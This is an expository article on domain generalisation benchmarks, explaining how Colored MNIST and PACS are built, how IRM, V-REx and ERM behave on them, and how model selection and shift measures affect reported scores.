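# Colored MNIST, PACS and the problem of choosing models for unseen environments

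## What is a benchmark with several environments meant to show?

Colored MNIST and PACS are image-classification benchmarks, fixed collections of labelled pictures on which researchers compare learning methods. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits tinted red or green. PACS consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Both divide their pictures into environments (many papers say "domains"), which are groups of examples collected or generated under one condition. A method trains on some of the environments and then classifies pictures from one it has never seen. Researchers take a high score on the unseen environment as evidence that the method learned features whose relation to the label stays the same when conditions change, and some go further and call those features causal.

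### Training and testing on one distribution

In supervised learning a program receives examples, each a pair of an input $x$ (say, a photograph) and a label $y$ ("cow"), and adjusts a function $f$ until $f(x)$ usually matches $y$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong each prediction is. The standard recipe, empirical risk minimisation or ERM, puts all $n$ training examples into one pool and looks for the function with the smallest average loss:

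$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Developers then measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on test examples that were not used in training. These normally come from the same source as the training examples. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. Testing it on new UN documents is "in distribution", while testing it on requests from ordinary users, which differ in vocabulary and sentence length, is "out of distribution". A good result on the UN documents does not guarantee a good result on the users' requests.

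Training and test sets are often similar because of how the data was prepared. The original NIST collection of handwriting came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST, the digit dataset behind Colored MNIST, was made by shuffling that collection so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object that shuffling discards the information a learner needs to tell a stable pattern from an accidental one.

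In a standard example of an accidental pattern, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on these photographs can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Grass is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in the training environments, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in every environment under consideration. It is plausibly also a causal feature, since the person who labelled the picture wrote "cow" because of the shape and would have done so even if the cow had stood on sand.

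Ordinary training does nothing to stop a model from relying on a spurious feature such as the grass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a model can score well even on fresh test data if those data share the same correlation.

### Holding out an environment

Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows in the first and 90% of the cows in the second stand on pasture. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies between them, and pooling the photographs hides that variation. Researchers record environments so that they can see it. Almost any known grouping can define the environments, such as hospitals, cities, periods of time, or the ten countries in an example from Bühlmann's *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018).

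Domain generalisation is the task of training a model on several labelled environments so that it predicts well in another, from which no data were available. Researchers usually hide one environment, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the hidden one. They typically repeat this with each environment hidden in turn and average the results, so a dataset with four environments yields four training problems.

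Domain adaptation is easier than domain generalisation because the learner also receives unlabelled inputs from the test environment, such as scans from a new hospital without the diagnoses. Unlabelled beach photographs, for example, would show that the grass is gone, and a method could adjust its features. In domain generalisation, the learner sees no inputs from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), whose *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced the DomainBed software for comparing domain generalisation methods, regard this setting as the closest approximation to real prediction problems, where nobody knows in advance how the data will shift.

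The theoretical aim is usually stricter than a good average. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss there. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues ask for the function with the smallest worst-case risk,

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment that could arise, including ones nobody has observed. A benchmark checks this on a single member of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ at a time. Without assumptions the problem has no solution, because an arbitrary test environment could have any relation to the training data, or none. The assumption that most of this literature makes comes from the study of causation.

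### From causes to invariance, and why not back again

A structural equation model describes a system by one equation per variable, and each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes plus random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider environments that arise from interventions of unknown kinds on unknown variables, with one restriction: no intervention touches the label. The label $Y$ then obeys the same equation everywhere,

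$$Y^e = g\big(X^e_{S^*},\, \varepsilon^e\big).$$

Here $X^e_{S^*}$ stands for the direct causes of the label in environment $e$, $g$ is a fixed function, and $\varepsilon^e$ is noise that is independent of those causes and has the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of the label given its direct causes is therefore the same in every environment, however much the inputs change. Bühlmann traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

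Without this restriction, even the animal's shape could lose its fixed relation to the label. This would happen if the annotators in the second country also wrote "cow" under pictures of bison, because the environment would then affect the label.

A feature can have an invariant relation to the label without being a cause of it. If both countries had photographed 80% of their cows and 80% of their camels on grass, grass would pass any comparison between the countries. Peters and colleagues make the general point with identical environments, where there are no differences to detect and many different sets of variables can pass. A single environment identifies no causes. More environments and stronger interventions reduce the number of candidates.

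Invariant causal prediction allows for the possibility that the environments are not sufficient to identify the right features. It tests every subset of the input variables for invariance and keeps only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass. With a test at the 5% level, the result contains only direct causes with probability at least 95%, if the assumptions hold. However, the procedure often returns few variables, or none. Training a neural network for invariance offers no comparable way to return an empty result, and it produces a classifier even when the environments are insufficient.

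Arjovsky and colleagues state a version of the converse, but it concerns all of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$: a predictor that is invariant under every valid intervention uses only the direct causes of the label. To reach that conclusion from a limited set of training environments, they need a further theorem, which covers linear models and requires the environments to be sufficiently diverse. The number of environments required grows with the size of the problem, and is about nineteen for ten input features and a representation of rank one (a single weighted sum of the inputs). They report that they could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear models such as neural networks, but in their experiments two environments often sufficed.

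Images add another difficulty. The procedure of Peters and colleagues requires measurements of the candidate causes, but an image supplies only pixels, and single pixels are not plausible causes of a label. The relevant causes, such as shape, are latent, so the learner has to construct them from the pixels. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) studied this case under favorable conditions, with environments that set all the latent causes to arbitrary values. They proved that the predictor with the best worst-case performance is then unique on the inputs that can occur, but the latent variables inside it are not. Any invertible function can scramble these variables without changing the predictions, as long as the final classifier undoes the scrambling. This is harmless for someone who only wants robust predictions, as Bing and colleagues note, but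 it is a reason not to treat a good score as proof that a network has recovered the causes.

Even the direction of causation between a digit's image and its label is open to disagreement. In the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization*, one student repeats the researcher Bernhard Schölkopf's view that digit recognition is anticausal, because the writer had a digit in mind and that digit caused the pixels. The other replies that people label the images in such datasets after seeing them, so the pixels cause the labels.

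### The training objectives

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, is the attempt by Arjovsky and colleagues to make invariance into something a neural network can optimise. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

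The expression $w \circ \Phi$ means "apply $\Phi$, then $w$", and the sum runs over the training environments. The constraint requires the same $w$ to be the best possible classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each environment separately. Here $\bar w$ stands for any rival classifier. A representation that includes grass violates the constraint, because the best weight on grass differs between the country with 80% and the country with 90%.

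Solving this exactly is hard, since every constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, exploits the freedom to move a transformation between representation and classifier, the same freedom behind the result of Bing and colleagues. It fixes $w$ at the number 1.0 and leaves all the learning to $\Phi$, which now outputs the prediction itself:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

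The symbol $\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}$ denotes the gradient, or slope, of the risk with respect to the dummy classifier $w$ at $w = 1.0$. If multiplying all the outputs by 1.01 or 0.99 would lower the loss in some environment, the slope in that environment is not zero and the objective adds a penalty. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ weights the penalty. When $\lambda = 0$, the objective is the sum of the risks, which is ERM if the environments are the same size.

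Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty under the name V-REx. It compares the risks themselves across the $m$ training environments:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $R_e(\theta)$ its risk in environment $e$, $\mathrm{Var}$ the variance, and $\beta \ge 0$ the weight of the penalty. A model that relies on grass does better in the country where grass is the more reliable cue, so its risks differ and the variance term grows. Sometimes the simplest way to equalise the risks is to do worse in the easiest environment, and Krueger and colleagues accept this in exchange for better performance elsewhere.

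A small example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows how differently the objectives behave. The cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, also of variance $\sigma^2$. $X_2$, an effect of the label, is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best weight for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments, but the best weight on $X_2$ alone is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. The table compares two rules using squared error as the loss, with figures calculated directly from these definitions.

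| Rule | Risk, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Risk, $\sigma^2 = 20$ | IRMv1 penalty before $\lambda$ | V-REx variance before $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict $Y$ as $X_1$ (the cause) | 10 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Predict $Y$ as $0.952\,X_2$ (the effect) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.0005 |

ERM ranks the effect rule first, with a total risk of about 2 against 30 for the cause rule. In a new environment where an intervention sets $X_2$ to a million, the effect rule has a squared error of roughly $10^{12}$, while the cause rule performs as before. IRMv1 ranks the cause rule first, but only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 8.5. V-REx ranks the effect rule first at every value of $\beta$, because the label is noisier in the second environment and the cause rule therefore has unequal risks. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They prove that equal risks lead to the causal rule when the causes are among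 the observed inputs, the environments correspond to a rich enough set of interventions on the inputs, and the label is equally predictable in every environment. The example violates the last condition. Each penalty therefore relies on its own assumption about what stays constant between environments.

### Why someone must choose λ

The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are hyperparameters, which are set before training, unlike the parameters that training adjusts. The learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the number of training steps are also hyperparameters. Training cannot set $\lambda$, because minimising the objective over $\lambda$ would drive it to zero and turn IRMv1 back into ERM. In the example above, $\lambda = 5$ and $\lambda = 10$ rank the two rules in opposite orders, and comparing training risks alone would favour the wrong rule.

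In ordinary supervised learning, developers settle such questions with a validation set, which consists of examples held back from the same distribution as the test data. They train with several settings and keep the model that does best on the validation set, a step known as model selection. In domain generalisation no such set exists, because by definition nobody has data from the test environment. In a synthetic experiment with three training environments, Arjovsky and colleagues used one of the three to choose $\lambda$. Other researchers did not report how they chose, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that some of them may have looked at the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard model selection as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and they consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for model selection. The common rules select a model by its performance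 on held-back training examples, a left-out training environment, or the test environment itself.

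## How is Colored MNIST built, and what does its score measure?

Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST to test IRM on images. They draw the labels and colours at random with known probabilities, so they can use simple arithmetic to work out how often each colour accompanies each label and what accuracy a network could reach without using colour. With photographs of cows, nobody knows exactly how often grass appears with the animal, or what accuracy a network could reach without using the grass.

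### From a digit to a coloured image

Colored MNIST reduces the ten grayscale digits of MNIST to two classes and then adds noise and colour:

1. Give the picture a preliminary label $\tilde y$, which is 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip $\tilde y$ with probability 0.25. The result is the final label $y$, which the network has to predict.
3. Copy $y$ into a colour code $z$, and flip $z$ with probability $p^e$. This probability is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.
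4. Colour the digit red if $z = 1$ and green if $z = 0$.

A picture of a 7 has the preliminary label 1. If the random draw in step 2 flips it, the final label is 0, and a network that answers "1" counts as wrong even though it recognized the digit correctly. Step 3 copies the 0 into the color code. In the training environment with $p^e = 0.2$, the code stays at 0 with probability 80%, which makes the 7 green. In the test environment, the same 7 with the same label is red with probability 90%.

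The table gives the probabilities of all four possible outcomes for a 7, calculated from the steps above.

| Outcome for a picture of a 7 | Training, $p^e = 0.2$ | Training, $p^e = 0.1$ | Test, $p^e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1, red | 60% | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Label 1, green | 15% | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Label 0, green | 20% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Label 0, red | 5% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The colour depends on the final label and not on the digit, so it carries information the shape lacks about whether the label was flipped. In the training environment with $p^e = 0.1$, 30% of the 7s are green, and three quarters of those have the label 0, so a green 7 there probably had its label flipped. In the test environment the same clue is misleading, because 96% of the green 7s have the label 1.

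If we ignore colour, 75% of the 7s have the label 1 in every environment. Shape is therefore the invariant feature and colour the spurious one. Shape helps determine the label, which helps determine the colour, the same causal order as $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ in the numerical example.

### What simple rules score

Colour agreement is the share of images in an environment whose colour matches the label under the rule that holds in training, red for 1 and green for 0. It equals $1 - p^e$. The accuracy of a few reference rules follows directly:

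| Rule | Training, $p^e = 0.2$ | Training, $p^e = 0.1$ | Both training environments pooled | Test, $p^e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (red means 1) | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone, read perfectly | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Colour read backwards (red means 0) | 20% | 10% | 15% | 90% |

The pooled column assumes that the two training environments are the same size. In it, colour beats shape by ten points.

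Combining shape and colour is no more accurate than using colour alone in the training environments. The two cues indicate different labels for 32.5% of the pooled training images, and colour is right in about 65% of those conflicts, so the most accurate policy is always to follow the colour. This gives an expected accuracy of 85% on fresh images from the training environments. No classifier can do better, so a network trained by ERM that learns colour has found the best solution to its training problem.

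The label noise in step 2 creates this situation. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly in every environment, and minimising the training error would favour shape over colour. In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues argue more generally that when some predictor has zero error in every environment, seeking zero training error is also sensible from the standpoint of invariance. With a quarter of the labels flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape wherever it agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. Colour agreement is above that threshold in both training environments and far below it in the test environment.

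### Why an invariant predictor stops at 75%

Suppose a network ignores colour and recognises the correct group of digits, 0–4 or 5–9, in a share $a$ of the images. Its answer matches the final label when it reads the digit correctly and the label was not flipped, or when it misreads the digit and the label was flipped:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.75\,a + 0.25\,(1 - a) = 0.25 + 0.5\,a$$

A model that reads every digit's shape correctly ($a = 1$) scores 75%, because the other quarter of the labels were flipped at random, regardless of shape. Better architectures and more data can bring $a$ closer to 1, but they cannot raise this maximum.

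The 75% ceiling holds only for predictors that ignore colour. A rule that predicts the label from colour, using the reverse of the training correlation, scores 90% in the test environment. A test score well above 75% would therefore suggest that the model had somehow learned about the reversal, rather than become better at recognising shapes. A network that gives the same answer for every image is also invariant, but it scores about 50% in every environment. Success on this benchmark means a score close to 75% that hardly changes between environments.

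### The results of 2019

Arjovsky and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks with no components designed for images. They ran each experiment ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy. They also trained a network by ERM on grayscale versions of the images, so it could not use colour.

| Method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
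|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| Random guessing (hypothetical) | 50 | 50 |
| Optimal invariant model (hypothetical) | 75 | 75 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

ERM did far worse than chance in the test environment, as expected of a network that relies mainly on colour. Its training accuracy was above 85%, the most that any general rule could reach, which suggests that the networks had also memorised some individual training images.

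The grayscale baseline is the fairest comparison for IRM because it shows how well this kind of network can classify by shape when there is no color. By the formula above, its 73.0% accuracy corresponds to reading the digit group correctly in 96% of the images. The baseline scored 6.1 points higher than IRM, a result Arjovsky and colleagues describe as only slightly better. Chance is 50% and the ceiling is 75%, so IRM covered about two thirds of the distance between them and the baseline covered more than nine tenths. IRM's results also varied more from run to run, and they depend on how the experimenters set $\lambda$ and the other hyperparameters.

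IRM's accuracy fell by 3.9 points between the training environments and the test environment, while the baseline's fell by 0.5. IRM's larger drop is probably due to some reliance on colour. To check invariance more directly, Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output, with a separate curve for each environment. The curves of an invariant predictor would coincide. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but diverged at extreme output values. The researchers suspect that there are too few examples at those values to estimate and remove small differences between the training environments.

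A short calculation shows what the test score measures. For any fixed classifier, let $A$ be its accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label, and $B$ its accuracy on images whose colour disagrees. Its expected accuracy in environment $e$ is then

$$(1 - p^e)\,A + p^e\,B,$$

which is $0.1A + 0.9B$ in the test environment. The score is mostly the accuracy on images whose colour contradicts the label. For the colour rule, $A$ is 100% and $B$ is 0%. For the perfect shape rule, both are 75%. ERM's 17.1% means that its $B$ was at most 19%. For IRM, the two accuracies in the table give roughly 72% for $A$ and 66% for $B$, if one treats the training figure as though it came from fresh images. One test score cannot determine both quantities. A weak shape reader with equal values of $A$ and $B$ can score the same as a better one that makes some use of colour.

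A high score also does not favour IRM's definition of invariance over every other. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that conditional domain adaptation, a family of methods that makes the features of each class look alike in all environments, could in principle solve Colored MNIST equally well. It would reject colour, because the share of red images among those labelled 1 differs between environments, and keep shape, because the mix of digits within each class is the same in all of them. The two approaches could perform differently if that mix varied, for example if one environment contained many 7s and few 5s. Conditional domain adaptation would then fail, while IRM might not.

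### Three splits instead of one

In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment of Colored MNIST in turn and averaged the scores, as they did for the other six datasets. They call the three environments +90%, +80% and −90%. Colour matches the label for 90% of the images in the first and 80% in the second. In the third, it contradicts the label for 90% of the images and matches it for 10%.

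Rotating which environment is held out for testing changes the problem, because the reversed environment is then sometimes in the training data. The table shows the most accurate rule on each pool of training images, again for environments of equal size.

| Hidden environment | Training environments | Pooled colour agreement | Most accurate rule in training | Expected score of that rule when tested |
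|---|---|---|---|---|
| +90% | +80% and −90% | 45% | Shape | 75% |
| +80% | +90% and −90% | 50% | Shape | 75% |
| −90% | +90% and +80% | 85% | Colour | 10% |

When +80% is hidden, the correlations between colour and label in the two training environments cancel out, so colour does not predict the label in the pooled data. When +90% is hidden, a slight reversed correlation remains, but using it to predict the label would be right only 55% of the time, against 75% for shape. ERM therefore learns to use shape in both cases, even without an invariance penalty. Only the split that hides −90% poses the problem the dataset was designed for.

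The theoretical average for ERM is $(75 + 75 + 10)/3$, or 53.3%. With hyperparameters chosen by training-environment validation, ERM scored 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%, a similar average of 51.5%.

The average of about 50% comes from two near-successes and one almost complete failure, not from guessing. Averaging also shrinks the difference that matters, which is the gain on the reversed split. A method that matched the ideal shape rule on that split would gain 65 points there over the colour rule, but its average would rise by only 21.7 points if the other two scores stayed the same. An untrained program that always answered 1 for red and 0 for green would average 60%, beating ERM using only the spurious feature.

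One method in DomainBed, ARM (adaptive risk minimisation), passed 75% on the two easier splits, scoring 82.0% with +90% hidden and 76.5% with +80% hidden. ARM uses an additional network to summarise the environment and gives that summary to the classifier along with each image. The summary probably captured the direction of the link between colour and digit. Most 7s are red in the +90% environment and green in the −90% environment, so a group of images shows the direction even without labels. A classifier trained on both directions can then use colour correctly in either, so the 75% ceiling for predictors that ignore colour does not apply to it. With −90% hidden, both training environments had the same direction, and ARM scored 10.2%.

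### A discrepancy in the flip rates

The description of the dataset in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz does not quite match their results. An appendix to the version published in 2021 gives the three environments the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The result tables have columns for +90%, +80% and −90%, which correspond to colour flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A rate of 0.3 would have been labelled +70%. The appendix also describes the values as the correlation between colour and label, but the column headings make sense only if the values are flip rates.

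The column headings are very probably right. Continuum, a separate software library that offers the same datasets, uses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in its *DomainBed* documentation. ARM's 76.5% also supports them. If the flip rate had been 0.3, colour agreement in that environment would have been 70%, and no combination of shape and colour could have been expected to exceed 75%. The DomainBed paper names the exact version of the code that produced its tables, and anyone reproducing them should take the rates from that code.

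### Which score a paper reports

Papers on domain generalisation report Colored MNIST accuracy in two ways that are not comparable. Some follow the 2019 design and report accuracy in the reversed environment, while others follow DomainBed and report the average over three splits. ERM's 17.1% in 2019 and its 51.5% in DomainBed reflect much the same failure, so the 34-point difference does not mean that ordinary training improved. A method that scores 60% in the reversed environment has largely stopped relying on colour, but one that averages 60% over the three splits may still misclassify most images in that environment. For example, if it scores about 72% and 73% on the easier splits, it scores only 35% on the reversed one.

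Column headings can also mislead, because tables with the same flip rates may report networks trained on different data. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) proposes another way to train for invariance and lists test accuracies for flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the same rates as in DomainBed's three columns. According to the caption, the environments with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 resemble the training environments. ERM scores 88.6% at a rate of 0.1 in that table, against 71.7% in DomainBed's +90% column, which has the same flip rate. The score is higher in the first table because the networks had trained on similar data, where following colour helps, whereas DomainBed's had trained on +80% and −90%, where it does not.

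Even two scores for the reversed environment can come from different experiments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz replaced the multilayer perceptron with a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, and split all 70,000 MNIST digits among the three environments without overlap. Their margins of error are standard errors over three repetitions of the whole study, including the hyperparameter search, while the margins reported in 2019 are standard deviations over ten training runs. The ±2.5 beside IRM's 66.9% would be about ±0.8 as a standard error.

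## What does PACS measure, and how does it differ from Colored MNIST?

PACS tests whether a network trained on some styles of picture recognises the same kinds of object in a style it has not seen. The name stands for its four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch), and each style is one environment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, built the dataset from seven classes that existing collections had in common: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The photographs came from Caltech256, the Sketchy database and Google Images. The paintings and cartoons also came from Google Images, and the sketches came from Sketchy and a Berlin collection of drawings by people.

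The 9,991 images consist of 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. The average score weights the four styles equally, so one misclassified photograph lowers it as much as 2.4 misclassified sketches. The mix of classes also differs by style. People make up 26% of the photographs but 4% of the sketches, and houses make up 17% of the photographs but 2% of the sketches. A network trained on the sketches can therefore learn that line drawings rarely show houses, a pattern unrelated to what houses look like.

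### Why photographs alone were too easy

Before PACS, the usual benchmarks contained only photographs. The environments in Office differed in the type of camera, and those in VLCS were four photo datasets whose pictures were composed differently. Li and colleagues objected to both because photographs are plentiful, so anyone who needs a model for a new kind of photograph can usually collect enough to train on. Sketches and paintings in a particular style are scarce, so a method that transfers knowledge from photographs would be useful there.

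They also found that ordinary training beat all the earlier specialised methods on VLCS. They took AlexNet, an early convolutional network pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and trained it further by ERM on the pooled VLCS environments. Its accuracy averaged 72.0%, against 68.6% for the best earlier method and 72.1% for their own method. To compare the difficulty of the two datasets, they measured how much accuracy fell when a network trained on the other environments instead of the one it was tested on. The average drop was 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS.

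The paper's own method gives each training environment a separate network, whose weights are the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that environment. For an unseen style, it uses only the shared part. The table compares this method with ERM and with uDICA, an earlier method that projects the features into a space where the training environments look alike.

| Hidden style | ERM | uDICA | Li and colleagues' method |
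|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 63.3 | 64.6 | 62.9 |
| Cartoon | 63.1 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Photo | 87.7 | 91.8 | 89.5 |
| Sketch | 54.1 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| Average | 67.1 | 68.0 | 69.2 |

The new method beat ERM by about two points on average, though ERM was slightly better on paintings. Results varied much more between styles than between methods. uDICA did best on photographs, and Li and colleagues attributed this to its use of unaltered ImageNet features, which were already tuned to photographs. They considered photographs the least useful style to hold out for testing because photographs are easy to obtain.

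### New appearances and reversed correlations

When sketches are the hidden style in PACS, the test images contain strokes and blank backgrounds that were rare or absent in training. The rule that connects an animal's form to its label barely changes, since an elephant drawn in pencil is still labelled an elephant. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, every combination of digit, colour and label in the test environment also occurs in training. Only the rates of these combinations change, which reverses the link between colour and label.

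Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, defined a separate measure for each kind of change. They consider features that do not determine the label, such as drawing style or colour. Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the probability densities of such a feature in the training and test environments. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values that occur in only one of the two environments, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains the values that occur in both. Diversity shift is

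$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz,$$

and correlation shift is

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} \big|p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

On $\mathcal{S}$, one of the densities is always zero, so $D_{\text{div}}$ is the share of each environment that has no counterpart in the other, averaged over the two. $D_{\text{cor}}$ compares the label probabilities at each shared value, and the square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either environment. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses the same division and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the distribution of labels given the inputs does not.

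Colored MNIST is simple enough to calculate both shifts by hand. Suppose the colour flip rate is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.9 in the test environment. Red and green each cover half the images in both, so the diversity shift is 0. The probability of label 1 falls from 90% to 10% among red images and rises from 10% to 90% among green images. The integral becomes a sum over two colours, and the correlation shift is $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8$. For colour alone, the correlation shift always equals the difference between the two flip rates.

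Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which environment an image and its label came from, then estimate the densities from the features it learns. On Colored MNIST, such a network can use the digit as well as the colour. This lowers the expected value, because colours are not evenly split within each digit (70% of the 7s are red in this training environment and 30% in the test environment). For a training flip rate of 0.1, the table compares both calculations with the published estimates.

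| Test flip rate | Calculated, colour alone | Calculated, digit group and colour | Estimate by Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |

The estimates agree closely with the second calculation, which is good evidence that the procedure works on this dataset. Ye and colleagues report a diversity shift of 0.00 and a correlation shift of 0.55 ± 0.13 for Colored MNIST with its usual environments. PACS is at the opposite extreme, with a diversity shift of 0.81 ± 0.05 and a correlation shift of 0.00.

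The PACS estimate is rougher. Across data splits and hidden styles, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.97 with one network, and another network once gave 2.68, although the definition caps the value at 1. The estimate of zero for correlation shift also needs careful interpretation. The definitions imply that $D_{\text{cor}}$ can be at most $1 - D_{\text{div}}$, because labels can only be compared where the environments overlap. With a diversity shift of 0.81, the correlation shift of PACS could not have exceeded 0.19. Ye and colleagues also balance the classes before measuring, which removes the shortage of houses and people among the sketches. Their network relies on the features that best separate the environments, which in PACS are mostly style, so a background that often accompanies one animal in the training pictures could mislead a classifier without raising the estimate.

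### Which methods do well on which shift

Ye and colleagues then compared 16 training methods, including ERM, on four datasets with mainly diversity shift, including PACS, and three with mainly correlation shift. Those three were Colored MNIST, a version of the CelebA face dataset in which gender predicts hair colour in training, and a version of NICO in which the background predicts whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle. On each dataset, a method scored +1 if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar, −1 if it was below, and 0 otherwise.

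No method had a higher total than ERM in both groups. The table gives some of the results. RSC suppresses the most predictive features during training so that the network has to use others, and MMD makes the distribution of features similar across environments.

| Method | PACS accuracy | Colored MNIST accuracy | Total, diversity datasets | Total, correlation datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
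| RSC | 82.8 ± 0.4 | 28.6 ± 1.5 | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7 ± 0.2 | 50.7 ± 0.1 | +2 | −1 |
| V-REx | 81.8 ± 0.1 | 56.3 ± 1.9 | −1 | +1 |
| IRM | 81.1 ± 0.3 | 60.2 ± 2.4 | −1 | 0 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a new method on both kinds of shift. The results support that advice, but they are weaker evidence that each method is good at a particular kind of shift. ERM's error bar on PACS rounds to zero, so MMD's lead of 0.2 points there received the same +1 as IRM's lead of 30 points on Colored MNIST. V-REx's positive total on the correlation datasets comes entirely from Colored MNIST, because it was indistinguishable from ERM on the faces and on NICO. IRM did worse than ERM on the faces.

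A gain on Colored MNIST was a poor predictor of a gain on PACS. IRM had the highest accuracy of all 16 methods on Colored MNIST but fell slightly below ERM on PACS. In DomainBed, ERM also performed about as well as most specialised methods on PACS. Ye and colleagues chose models differently for the two datasets, using training-environment validation for PACS but accuracy on the test environment for Colored MNIST.

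### What a PACS score leaves open

PACS has no reference value like the 75% ceiling on Colored MNIST. Nobody knows which features in PACS are invariant, or how accurate a network could be with those features alone. A network that recognises 80% of the sketches might use outlines, body proportions, small details such as an elephant's trunk or a guitar's strings, or some mixture that varies by class. Researchers also can't compute separate scores for images where a spurious cue agrees with the label and images where it disagrees, because nobody has marked which images are which.

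Even an animal's outline may fail IRM's strict test, which requires the same classifier to be optimal in every environment. Dogs outnumber horses by almost two to one among the paintings (379 to 201), but horses are slightly more common among the sketches. If a four-legged outline could be either animal, the better guess is "dog" in a painting and "horse" in a sketch. The optimal classifier therefore differs between the two environments, even though dogs and horses have the same shape in both.

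A designer who knows what will change between the training and test images can use that knowledge to raise the PACS score. Earlier studies had found that convolutional networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. In *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020) therefore replaced each training picture, with a probability of 10%, with a version that had the same content but another picture's texture. The label stayed the same, so texture became a less reliable cue.

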